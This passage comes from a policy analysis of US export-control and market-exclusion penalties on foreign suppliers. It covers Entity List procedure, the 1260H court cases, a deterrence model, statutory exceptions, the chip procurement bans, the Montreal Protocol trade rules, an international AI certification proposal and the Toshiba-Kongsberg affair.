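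The Entity List has a simpler procedure, a vote by the End-User Review Committee, which consists of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. Any member agency can propose a name. The committee must vote within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which was current in August 2026. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the president. When the Treasury takes no part, three of the four agencies can therefore list a company, and any one of the four can keep it listed unless another agency appeals.

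### Which mistakes each trigger invites

A trigger based on a list of items errs mostly by missing suppliers that should be barred. It is fair to companies because they can check in advance whether the law covers their product, but a dishonest company can offer a machine that falls slightly below the listed specification. New technology also reaches the market before governments agree to list it. Wrongful listings of suppliers are less common, but they can still occur if officials look only at the item, because a machine on the list may have gone to a harmless user such as a pipe factory.

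A "material contribution" test covers the unlisted machine but gives sellers less warning. Nobody has fixed how large a contribution must be to count as material, and an ordinary pump might qualify if a weapons plant could not run without it. The main danger is listing a firm that had no reason to think its goods were sensitive. If the law instead requires officials to show what the buyer did with the goods, they may fail to list a firm that did help, because they may never find out how the goods were used. GAO notes that most other nonproliferation authorities require a judgment about end use, but the reporting duty under INKSNA does not. State Department officials praised the act for its flexibility.

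The word "knowingly" protects the honest seller of that pump, but also one who took care not to ask questions or who sold through a middleman. Proof of knowledge is often in emails and sales records abroad, which American officials cannot easily obtain. So this trigger misses suppliers, probably the careful ones most often. Lawmakers can narrow the gap by treating a seller as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that the goods were going to a weapons programme, as American law on foreign bribery does for corrupt payments.

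Under a "significant risk of diversion" test, officials ask whether goods sent to a firm are likely to end up with a forbidden user, so they can act before any weapon benefits. This test is more likely than the others to lead to wrongful listings, because a distributor in a transit port may look risky based only on its location and customers. That harm is tolerable when a listing only imposes a licence requirement, as on the Entity List. An import ban over something the firm has not done would be harder to defend. When BIS widened the reasons for adding parties to the Entity List in 2008, it also wrote a right to request removal into the rules (Federal Register, 2008).

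The required strength of the evidence matters as much as the trigger. The House committee behind the original version of INKSNA intended "credible information" to be a very low standard, met if a reasonable person would see "a substantial possibility that a transfer has occurred". Read literally, this would require the State Department to report a firm even if it was probably innocent. That is a weak basis for a public penalty, though it may be acceptable for a report to two congressional committees. The exemptions for ignorance and immaterial goods only partly make up for this weakness, because they help a firm only if the president finds in its favour.

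### How far a listing spreads through a corporate group

The weapons statutes extend a penalty to a firm's parent, subsidiaries and affiliates only if they took part in the conduct. Under the chemical and biological provision of the U.S. Code, the penalty applies automatically to a successor company. It also applies to a parent or subsidiary that "knowingly assisted" in the conduct, and to an affiliate, such as a sister company, that knowingly assisted and that the guilty firm controls in fact. The nuclear provision is slightly narrower, since a related company must have assisted "materially and with requisite knowledge". These tests protect companies that weren't involved, but they are easy to get around. A toolmaker under an import ban could let a sister company take its American orders. To extend the ban to the sister company, officials would have to prove that it knowingly helped with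 the original sale.

An ownership test avoids the need for that proof. The Treasury already treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it. BIS adopted a similar test, the Affiliates Rule, for the Entity List in September 2025, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027 as part of a trade truce with China. During the suspension, a company's listing does not cover its legally separate subsidiaries.

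The rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners. Suppose companies A and B are on the Entity List, and A owns 30% of company C while B owns 20%. Their combined 50% meets the threshold, so the restrictions would apply to C, even if neither A nor B controls C and C has done nothing wrong. If A and B faced different restrictions, C would generally get the stricter ones. The table applies the test, as National Law Review describes it, to some variations. D is an unlisted foreign company.

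| Who owns C | Share that counts | Does the rule cover C? |
|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A 30%, B 19% | 49% | No |
| A 49%, with the right to appoint most of the board | 49% | No, because only ownership counts |
| D 50%, and A owns 50% of D | 50% | Yes, although A's economic share of C is only 25% |
| A 100%, but C is an American company | None | No, because the rule applies only to foreign companies |

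A listed owner could avoid the rule by selling one percentage point of its stake, perhaps to a friendly buyer. The rule also leaves much of the investigation to exporters. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must settle the question, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies before it ships.

Neither test is ideal for an import ban. The participation test lets a guilty group keep selling through its other companies, while the ownership test would exclude an innocent joint venture because of who bought its shares. Congress could combine them by presuming that a majority-owned subsidiary took part unless it shows that it did not. Officials would then not have to prove what each company in the group knew.

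### Late reports

INKSNA requires a report to Congress every six months. GAO found that State had delivered six reports covering 2006 to 2014, when the law required 18. Since State cannot penalise a firm before reporting it, late reports delayed penalties. On average, penalties came 28 months after the end of the year in which State had learned of the transfers. In December 2014, State penalised 23 foreign persons for transfers it had learned of in 2011, a delay much longer than a trading company needs to close and reopen under a new name.

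State caused part of the delay by handling each year's cases as a batch. It did not send a report until it had settled every case in the batch, so one difficult case could hold up the rest. Officials told GAO that negotiations and relations with the countries involved could slow the process, particularly during internal approvals. The Deputy Secretary spent more than a year on the 2011 cases.

GAO recommended that State reconsider the process. State agreed, but said it had to clear its backlog first and that the cases needed careful vetting. Some transfers do take years to investigate, but that does not justify delaying cases that are ready. The reports had also been taking longer even though Congress had not widened the law since 2006. In a later report on Iran's missile programme, GAO found that State was continuing with its INKSNA process.

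### What American courts have required

The most revealing recent lawsuits concern the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, called the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that created it. The department lists companies for their ties to the Chinese state and armed forces, not for a particular sale, but the effects are like those of a market-exclusion penalty. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and in 2027 it will also be barred from buying their products through third parties. The June 2026 update added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). That brought the total to 188 companies, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*.

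Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, won an early case in March 2021 over an older version of the list, which barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. The department's evidence was an award to Xiaomi's founder for service to the country and the company's plans to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence, according to *Court blocks Trump ban on phone maker* (2021) from ECNS, a Chinese state news service. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including makers of infant formula and chili sauce, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He was also "somewhat skeptical" that weighty national security interests were at stake (Mint, *Xiaomi wins court ruling blocking US ban on smartphone maker*). The department removed Xiaomi from the list in May. That month the same judge halted the ban on a second company, Luokung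 Technology, according to The Epoch Times' *Chinese Military Firms Challenge Pentagon to Reverse Trump's Investment Ban* (2021).

Five years later, the department lost in a similar way to WuXi AppTec, which researches and makes drugs for other companies. The department's public justification for the listing was one sentence alleging indirect state ownership and indirect ties to the army and a defence-science agency. WuXi first saw the reasoning behind it during the lawsuit. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the grounds as a 5.32% stake that the department attributed to a fund of a state aircraft maker, several studies with universities that the defence-science agency supervises, and one study with an army hospital.

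Chief Judge James Boasberg found all three grounds factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), and on 7 August he barred the department from enforcing the listing. The small news site Bureaucracy Times reported in *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) that the department had confused the share of WuXi the fund owned with the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. A small fund can put 5% of its money into a large company and own almost none of that company.

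WuXi earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers, and some of them cancelled contracts within weeks of the listing. The court found that later relief could not repair this harm. An inaccurate listing can therefore do much of its damage before a judge rules, even if the ruling comes within two months.

In other cases the firm could not see the evidence. The department gave DJI, a Chinese drone maker, a report on its January 2025 listing, but blacked out the whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge upheld the listing without reading that explanation, relying on other parts of the report and on the government's arguments in court. An appeals court held in August 2026 that this was a mistake, because courts may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave (Judge Garcia, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States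 Department of Defense*, 2026). The trial judge can now read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it. Congress has allowed the government to show such material to the judge alone.

The appeals court was far less demanding about the quality of the evidence. The department had relied on a news article about the benefits of a Chinese technology programme to infer that DJI, one of the programme's 1,636 recognised centres, received state subsidies. The court accepted the inference because a decision needs only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". Xiaomi and WuXi won under much the same standard, so officials can still lose if nobody checks the facts.

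DJI also complained that it had received no warning, but it lost. It argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was implausible for the company that leads the world drone market. Four days later, Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, won by arguing instead that the listing had taken away its right to compete for government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) ruled that the department should have given Hesai its unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the decision became final. The government had warned that companies would use the notice to hide their ownership. The court accepted that officials may sometimes postpone notice for such a reason, but held that they must explain why the particular firm poses that risk.

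The Hesai ruling matters for the weapons statutes because most of them include a procurement ban. If courts extend the ruling to these statutes, State would have to show a supplier its unclassified evidence before listing the company, not just consult the supplier's government. This right rests on the Constitution, so a firm with substantial business in the United States could probably claim it, but one with no property or business there probably could not.

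### Getting off a list

Companies that win in court are not always removed from the list. The appeals court left Hesai on it while the department reconsiders, and DJI also remains listed. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, won an injunction in October 2026, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The department removed WuXi in November, but its notice said that the removal was "without prejudice to relisting", as quoted in Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The judge had said that the department could list WuXi again if it explained the evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec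 After Court Injunction* (2026).

A firm can also ask the agency that listed it to remove it. For the Entity List, Bureau of Industry and Security rules require the firm to send a written request, with its reasons, to the chair of the End-User Review Committee. The agencies then vote under the same 30-day rule, and the firm cannot appeal to anyone else in the Commerce Department. The bureau says the committee also reviews the whole list every year. The main obstacle to removal is that the vote must be unanimous. An official who agrees to remove a firm may be blamed if it offends again, but risks very little by refusing.

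Under the nuclear statute, the president can end the penalty after at least 12 months if he certifies to Congress that reliable information shows the firm has stopped helping others pursue a nuclear bomb and that it has given reliable assurances for the future. So a supplier knows what it has to do to get the penalty lifted. But because an innocent firm has nothing to stop, the wording suits a guilty firm better than one that officials listed by mistake.

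A penalty loses much of its purpose if a firm has no practical way off the list. A firm that expects to remain excluded whatever it does has no reason to give up its remaining customers, and may come to depend on them. But if removal is too easy, a trading company can promise to stop and then resume under another name. Officials could require more than a promise, such as the right to inspect the firm's export records for several years after its removal.

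## Choosing the penalty, its length and its exceptions

Officials who can prove their case must still decide which penalty to impose, how long it should last, and which of the firm's sales to exempt. The statutes settle much of this in advance. Where officials have a choice, they should first look at how the firm earns its money.

Suppose a foreign toolmaker earns $50 million a year in the United States, including $2 million from federal agencies. A procurement ban would cost it at most $2 million a year, while an import ban would put the whole $50 million at risk. Export denial would cost it nothing if it builds its machines entirely from parts made in its own country. But of the three penalties, only export denial would hurt a phone maker that uses American chip technology and has no American customers.

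The missile statute bases the penalty on the item sold, regardless of what would hurt the firm most. After a Category II sale, section 73 takes away only federal contracts relating to "missile equipment or technology" and licences for such technology. Few makers of winding machines have such contracts. The import ban is nearly the only penalty that would hurt an ordinary manufacturer, and it is not automatic. There is still a good reason to grade penalties, because a firm that lost everything for selling one crate of carbon fibre would have nothing more to lose by selling a rocket engine.

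### When exclusion deters

A firm that cares only about profit will turn down a forbidden deal if it expects to lose more from exclusion than it would earn from the deal. This gives a simple condition:

p × (1 − r) × L × T > G

Here p is the chance that the government lists the firm, L is the yearly profit the firm earns in the markets that would close, and T is the number of years of exclusion. The firm will usually win back some of the lost business by selling elsewhere, and r is the share it recovers. G is the profit from the forbidden deal.

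Suppose the deal would earn $20 million, the closed markets are worth $50 million a year, exclusion lasts two years, and the firm can recover half of what it loses. A listing would then cost the firm 0.5 × $50 million × 2, or $50 million. The expected loss, p × $50 million, exceeds the deal's earnings only if p, the chance of a listing, is above 0.4. A firm that puts that chance at one in three will take the deal. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps G, the deal's earnings, at $20 million.

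| Case | L | r | T | Loss if listed | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban, as above | $50m | 0.5 | 2 years | $50m | 0.40 |
| Procurement ban only | $2m | 0.5 | 2 years | $2m | No p is high enough |
| No sales in the closed market | $0 | 0.5 | 2 years | $0 | No p is high enough |
| One-year import ban | $50m | 0.5 | 1 year | $25m | 0.80 |
| Five-year import ban | $50m | 0.5 | 5 years | $125m | 0.16 |
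| Exceptions cover 60% of sales | $20m | 0.5 | 2 years | $20m | No p is high enough |
| Allied markets close too | $100m | 0.2 | 2 years | $160m | 0.125 |

When L is zero, better intelligence and longer bans make no difference, because the firm has nothing to lose. The procurement ban is almost as weak here, because even a firm certain of being listed would give up $2 million to earn $20 million.

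Closing allied markets helps in two ways. The firm loses its profits there, so L rises, and it has fewer places to sell the goods it can no longer sell in America, so r falls. In the table, the two changes together lower the threshold to 0.125. Doubling L while r stayed at 0.5 would lower it only to 0.2.

The condition also applies to export denial, but with different definitions of L and r. L is then the profit on every product, sold anywhere, that needs the denied parts, and r is the share of that profit the firm can keep by finding other parts. For a firm like the phone maker, this L can be far larger than anything it could earn in the American market.

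Delay weakens the threat of a ban, and GAO found long delays under INKSNA. If the ban starts three years after the deal and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the present value of its loss falls by about a quarter. In the base case, p would then have to exceed 0.53.

The condition leaves out some of the ways customers respond to a ban. Those who have found another supplier may stay with it after the ban ends, so the effective T can be longer than the legal one. Some customers also leave when the law doesn't require it, as WuXi's American clients did when they cancelled contracts over a listing that concerned only the Defense Department's purchases.

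But p may fall as the penalty gets heavier, because officials hesitate to use a penalty that hurts their own country's factories or angers an ally. If Congress raised T from two years to five and officials became half as likely to act, the firm's expected loss would grow by only a quarter. Congress can raise p directly by easing the burden of proof. For example, when an item on the MTCR list goes to a state that supports terrorism, the missile statute presumes that the item was designed for a missile on the list unless evidence shows otherwise.

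Money claims can add to the firm's loss regardless of its sales. The CoCom section of the U.S. Code requires the president to open talks with the firm and its government about compensation, in proportion to what the United States and its allies spend on new defences to offset the Soviet gain. If the Attorney General also sues, the award cannot exceed the net loss to national security. An expected claim of $30 million would lower the threshold in the base case from 0.4 to 0.25. But a firm with no American assets could probably ignore the judgment unless courts in its own country would enforce it.

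### Terms and waivers

The three weapons statutes that include an import ban differ in how long the penalty lasts and how the president can lift it early.

| Penalty | Term | General waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Missile transfers (section 73) | Two years for Category II; at least two years for Category I and for the import ban | At any time, if "essential" to national security, with 45 working days' notice to Congress |
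| Chemical and biological weapons (50 USC 4613) | At least 12 months, and then until the president certifies that the firm has stopped | Only after 12 months, if "important" to national security, with 20 days' notice |
| CoCom violations (50 USC 4611) | Two to five years; no minimum where the penalty is discretionary | None |

A minimum term stops officials from lifting the penalty early for diplomatic reasons. Without one, the firm's government could ask for relief a week after the listing, and officials who needed that government's help on something else would be tempted to agree. A maximum term keeps the firm from staying barred because officials have lost interest in its case. But customers then know when the firm will be back, so loyal ones may stock up and wait.

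Under the chemical and biological rule in the U.S. Code, a firm has some control over T. A firm that makes one sale and then stops could return to the market after 12 months, so its T is 1 and p has to exceed 0.8 in the example. A firm that means to keep supplying a germ-weapons programme faces a ban with no end date. The rule is therefore better at stopping a regular supplier than at discouraging a company tempted by one large order.

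Waivers protect the country from its own penalty, for example when its army depends on the firm or when a listing would wreck a negotiation. The president can waive the missile penalty before the firm has lost anything, but must first explain the waiver in writing to four committees of Congress. In 1996 Congress lengthened the notice period from 20 working days to 45. The chemical and biological statute makes the standard and the notice for a waiver easier to meet, but the penalty must normally run for a full year first. That year probably deters firms more than the stricter wording of the missile waiver does.

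A firm whose goods America needs will factor the likelihood of a waiver into its calculation. If it puts its chance of being listed at one in two but expects the president to waive the penalty half the time, its real p is 0.25, and the deal in the example is profitable again. The firms with the largest American sales have the most to lose from a penalty, but they are often the hardest for American buyers to replace, which gives them more reason to expect a waiver. A president can also avoid imposing the penalty, without notifying anyone, by never making the determination that triggers it.

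The missile statute also gives honest sellers some certainty. Anyone may ask the Secretary of State for an advisory opinion on a planned sale. If the Secretary advises that the sale would not lead to a penalty and the firm relies on that opinion in good faith, the United States may not penalise the firm for that sale. This barely weakens the deterrent, since a firm with something to hide is unlikely to ask, and it lets officials learn of some sales while they can still object.

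### What the exceptions protect

All three statutes also exempt similar lists of goods and services from the start, but the exemptions differ in legal force. Under the missile and CoCom provisions, the president "shall not" apply the ban to exempt items, while under the chemical and biological statute he "shall not be required" to, so he may ban them anyway. The missile exceptions apply only to the import ban, so the president has to use a waiver if the Pentagon needs to buy from a firm that has lost its government contracts under that statute.

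The exceptions for defence goods keep the armed forces from losing a weapon halfway through production. They cover existing contracts (including options to order more), joint production agreements with allies, and essential goods from a sole supplier. The CoCom section allows the sole-supplier exception only if officials can identify no alternative supplier, while the other two require only that alternatives are not "readily or reasonably available". Under the chemical and biological statute, a company that makes a unique radar part could therefore aid a germ-weapons programme and still sell that part to the Pentagon.

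The exception for existing contracts protects American companies that ordered in good faith. The cut-off is the day the president publishes his intention to act or, under the CoCom section, notifies Congress of it. A firm that expects to be listed can sign long contracts before that day, and it may well have time to do so, because consultations with its government can delay a chemical or biological penalty by up to 180 days. In the table above, contracts and other exceptions that cover 60% of the firm's sales are enough to remove the deterrent.

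Congress exempted spare parts and servicing to protect people who already own the firm's machines. Without this exemption, a factory in Ohio that did nothing wrong could lose a production line because a bearing failed. But makers of expensive machines often earn much of their profit from parts and maintenance, and the exemption lets them keep that income. The statutes on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons exempt servicing only where no other company can readily do it, while the CoCom section exempts all routine servicing.

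The CoCom section exempts information and technology unconditionally, while the other two statutes exempt them only if they are "essential to United States products or production". The exemption lets American engineers keep access to the designs, software and manuals they rely on. At least under the CoCom wording, it also offers a way around the import ban, because a toolmaker that can no longer ship its machines to America could license the design to an American factory and collect royalties.

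Only the chemical and biological statute exempts medical and humanitarian items. Congress may have added the exemption because companies able to help a germ-weapons programme often also make vaccines and drugs. A drug company listed under this statute, the one most likely to apply to it, could therefore keep much of its American business.

### Parts inside other companies' goods

The last common exception covers "component parts, but not finished products, essential to United States products or production". The CoCom section defines a component part as an article that cannot be used for its purpose until it is built into another product, and that is substantially transformed in the process. It defines a finished product as one that works on its own. A machine tool is therefore a finished product, while a chip is usually a component part.

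A chipmaker under an import ban would have two ways to keep selling to American customers. If an American company imported the chips to build servers and could not do without them, the exception for components would probably apply. If a factory in Mexico built the chips into servers and shipped those to Texas, the ban would not cover the servers, because it covers only products that the sanctioned firm produced. The CoCom definition explicitly excludes goods in which another company has substantially transformed the parts.

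Lawyers could argue over whether soldering a chip to a circuit board transforms the chip. If it does not, the chip does not meet the definition of a component and loses the exception. The chemical and biological statute does not define the terms, so officials or judges would have to decide what they mean.

Congress had sensible reasons for the exception. A ban on a small part can stop an assembly line that employs thousands of people, and a customs officer who opens a server cannot easily tell who made every chip in it. But the exception means that an import ban has the least effect on firms whose products are built into other goods. The ban also does not cover goods made *with* a sanctioned firm's product. A foreign factory can buy a banned machine tool, use it to make car parts, and export the parts to the United States.

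### Sections 889 and 5949

Congress went further in two procurement laws aimed at Chinese technology. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from certain Chinese makers, including Huawei and ZTE. Part A stops federal agencies from buying the equipment, and Part B stops them from contracting with any company that uses it. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, Part B effectively makes contractors remove the equipment from their entire business, including operations unrelated to the government. Contractors had little time to prepare, since Part B took effect two years after Congress passed the law, as Mondaq's *Section 5949* points out.

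Part B makes a weak penalty strong. Sales to American agencies were never likely to matter much to Huawei, but many banks, airlines and software companies want federal contracts, and they have to choose between those contracts and the equipment. This raises L in the deterrence condition from the profit on government sales to the profit on sales to all the government's contractors, including their offices abroad. The contractors bear much of the cost, because they have to search their networks and replace any of the equipment they find.

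Section 5949 concerns chips from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). In September 2022, Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn proposed adding these chips to both parts of section 889. That would have barred from government work any company that used a computer with a single SMIC chip. Congress instead passed section 5949 as a separate law that December, with a five-year delay.

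The ban starts on 23 December 2027. Congress gave the government until December 2025 to write its rules, according to Mondaq's *New Prohibition On Federal Purchases Of Certain Semiconductor Products And Services*. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published its proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), two months late. It took comments until 20 April and appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

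Unlike the weapons statutes, section 5949 covers products and services that contain a barred component. Part A bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that include one of the chips, whoever assembled them. For critical systems, Part B also bars products that use other products containing the chips. In the FAR Council's example, an agency may not buy a drone's ground control station for a critical system if the drone contains a covered chip, even if the station contains none. Unlike section 889, neither part stops a contractor from using the chips in its own offices.

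The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can also extend the ban to chips from other companies that they find to be owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Commerce can add countries to that list. If the secretaries name a company after an agency has signed a contract, the contract can continue unless the parties modify it to include that company's chips.

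The proposed exceptions resemble those in the weapons statutes. Agencies may keep anything they already own and buy spare parts and support for it as long as it lasts. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. Most commercial services are exempt, but IT and telecommunications services are not. An official can, for example, stay in a hotel whose door locks contain a YMTC chip. An agency head can also waive the ban for two years at a time if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not endanger critical security interests. The council calls exceptions and waivers a "bridge" to compliance, but it sets no limit on how many times a waiver can be renewed.

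A ban on components depends on knowing where the components came from. Before bidding, a company would have to make a reasonable inquiry and certify that its products contain no covered chips. It may rely on certificates from its suppliers and does not need an independent audit. A contractor that later finds or suspects a covered chip must report it within 72 hours, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. Contractors that report in time are generally safe from civil liability if another company assembled the product. A contractor that assembled the product itself must also show a serious effort to find and remove the chips. The seller pays for any repairs.

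The council expects all this to cost the public and the government $530 million in the first year and about $150 million in each later year, or $1.86 billion over ten years before discounting. SMIC's losses are separate from these costs. It loses whatever business it had in products for the American government, and perhaps more if manufacturers find it simpler to drop its chips from a whole product line than to build a separate version for federal buyers. The proposal encourages manufacturers to drop the chips from the whole line, because it requires companies subject to the disclosure duty to tell their private customers about the chips as well.

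Both sections aim to keep equipment that China might tamper with out of American systems. They do not punish forbidden sales, so they give the named firms no reason to turn down any particular deal. But Congress could combine the scope of section 5949 with the trigger of a weapons statute. A foreign chipmaker that knowingly supplied a missile programme would then lose federal sales of every product containing its chips. American contractors would still have to trace those chips, and they would have far less than five years to prepare.

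### Exclusion by several governments

A firm barred by only one government can still try to recover its sales in other markets. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how governments can close their markets together, though it applied to countries rather than firms. Under the current trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, each party has had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-member countries since 1990 and exports to them since 1993. Later amendments added more groups. The original 1987 article, also published by UNEP, was milder because its export ban applied only to certain developing countries.

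The negotiators also had to account for products containing the chemicals, because a country outside the treaty could have sold refrigerators instead of the chemicals inside them. The protocol therefore required the parties to list these products and ban imports of them from non-parties, though a party could opt out by objecting to the list. For products made with the chemicals but not containing them, the parties only had to determine whether a ban was feasible. Electronics makers, for example, used one of the chemicals as a solvent to clean circuit boards, and a customs inspector would find no trace of it on the finished board.

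The treaty allowed trade with a non-party to continue if a meeting of the parties found the country in full compliance with the controls and the country had submitted data to prove it. A party that had not accepted the controls on a newer chemical counted as a non-party for that chemical. A government could therefore always regain the market by complying with the controls, but under the American weapons statutes a firm often has to wait out a minimum term even if it stops the offending conduct at once.

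The trade rules were meant to bring countries into the treaty and to stop producers from moving to countries outside it. According to Brack, a researcher who wrote a book on the rules, negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Brack concluded in the book that the rules had contributed significantly to attracting signatories.

By 2000, 170 states had joined the Montreal Protocol (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). That number does not show how much the trade rules achieved, because the treaty also offered developing countries money and extra time, and industry found affordable substitutes for many of the chemicals. DeSombre describes the experience in the subtitle as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular", which is a fair warning against copying the treaty for a technology that has no substitute.

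A treaty like this changes three quantities in the deterrence condition. It closes more markets, so L rises and r falls. And p is close to 1, because everyone knows which countries have joined and nobody has to prove what a particular firm sold to whom. But a careful company in a non-party country loses its markets along with a careless one, and can do little except lobby its government.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for advanced AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than firms or AI projects, as meeting minimum safety standards. National regulators would apply the standards to companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from countries without a certificate. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.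 The proposal draws on the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and controlling money laundering.

Its most interesting feature is that, after a transition period, a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws included the import and export bans. Normally each government would like others to bear the cost of a ban while its own companies keep trading, much as Seagate kept selling to Huawei when its competitors stopped. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own access to all the other markets. As Trager and colleagues put it, countries would have to act collectively to *avoid* enforcing the regime.

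The component problem is much worse for AI than for refrigerators or chips. A model used to design a car leaves nothing in the car that an inspector could find, and almost any product could soon have some AI in its supply chain. The enforcement rule might help, because if every certified country kept uncertified AI out of its economy, customs officers could concentrate on goods from uncertified countries. But they would still have to decide how much use of uncertified AI should bar a product. A ban on every shirt whose maker had used an uncertified chatbot to write an email would be absurd, and a rule limited to products and services sold as AI would miss most of the trade. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a country could hold a certificate while its army ignored the standards.

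The plan also depends on who joins first. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and then expand. A group that included neither the United States nor China could close only a modest market to them, and its members would lose access to some of the best AI systems. If only one of the two joined, exclusion would cost both sides a great deal, and smaller countries that trade heavily with both would have a strong reason to delay choosing between them.

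## Foreign firms that were shut out, 1987 to 2026

The best-documented market-exclusion penalty concerns submarine propellers. A propeller makes noise as its blades pass through the uneven water behind a submarine's hull and fins, and small flaws in the blades add to the noise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explained that a computer-controlled machine tool can cut a mathematically defined blade precisely enough to avoid those flaws. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that a spy ring led by the American navy man John Walker told Moscow that the United States was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. The Soviet Union then looked for a suitable tool in the West.

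### The sale to Leningrad

Early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8% owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines that could each move along nine axes at once to shape a propeller 30 feet across. Each machine stood two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, and the four cost $17.4 million in total, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guide the cutting and the software for designing propellers. The trading house C. Itoh handled the export.

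CoCom members had agreed not to sell machine tools with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine therefore applied to export a two-axis model, and told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that an electric utility in Leningrad would use it. Kongsberg, which supplied the computers, told Norwegian officials that they were for the two-axis model. MITI's inspectors did not question the application, and no Japanese official noticed that Toshiba Machine shipped a different model. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where two were in place by December 1983. Under a second contract that year, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million and passed them off as drilling machines.

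An inquiry that Toshiba Corporation later paid for offered a possible motive. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, Toshiba Machine had refused a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s and then watched a rival with frustration. A firm has less reason to refuse a forbidden order if it expects a competitor to take it.

Wrubel gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow demanded money for his silence, and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. According to The Christian Science Monitor, MITI investigated and dropped the matter, then reopened it after a Washington Times story on 20 March 1987. Toshiba Machine lied to the ministry again, in statements bearing its president's seal. On 30 April, Japanese police raided 14 of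 the company's offices and employees' homes.

### Penalties in Japan and Norway

In May 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 communist countries for one year. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. King's College London estimates that Toshiba Machine lost more than $100 million, or 12% of its exports, although Japan later lifted the ban for sales to China.

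The criminal penalties were small. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the machines because a three-year time limit had expired, so the convictions covered only the parts and software that Toshiba Machine sent later.

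Norway had the same problem, with a limit of two years. It charged one man, a sales manager at Kongsberg Trading, the subsidiary that had made the sale. But the government owned the company, so it could act without a court. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) record that Norway announced the closure of Kongsberg Trading on 29 April 1987. Kongsberg replaced the parent company's chief executive, stopped supporting the equipment in Leningrad and barred everyone who had worked on Soviet-bloc sales from future jobs in the group. According to King's College London, state ownership also made investigators reluctant to ask how much Kongsberg's management had known.

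Toshiba Machine's president resigned over the scandal in May, and the parent company's chairman and chief executive followed on 1 July. The Los Angeles Times' *The Toshiba Affair* (1987) reported that Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone called the sale "a grave act of treachery". By September Japan had raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three.

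### The fight in Congress

Many members of Congress thought the two firms had been punished too lightly, and several smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of reporters. American export law did not cover the sale because the machines contained nothing American. At the end of June 1987, the Senate voted 78 to 19 against permanently banning everything Toshiba and Kongsberg sold in the United States. It instead adopted an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have barred imports from both groups, including the parent companies, for two to five years.

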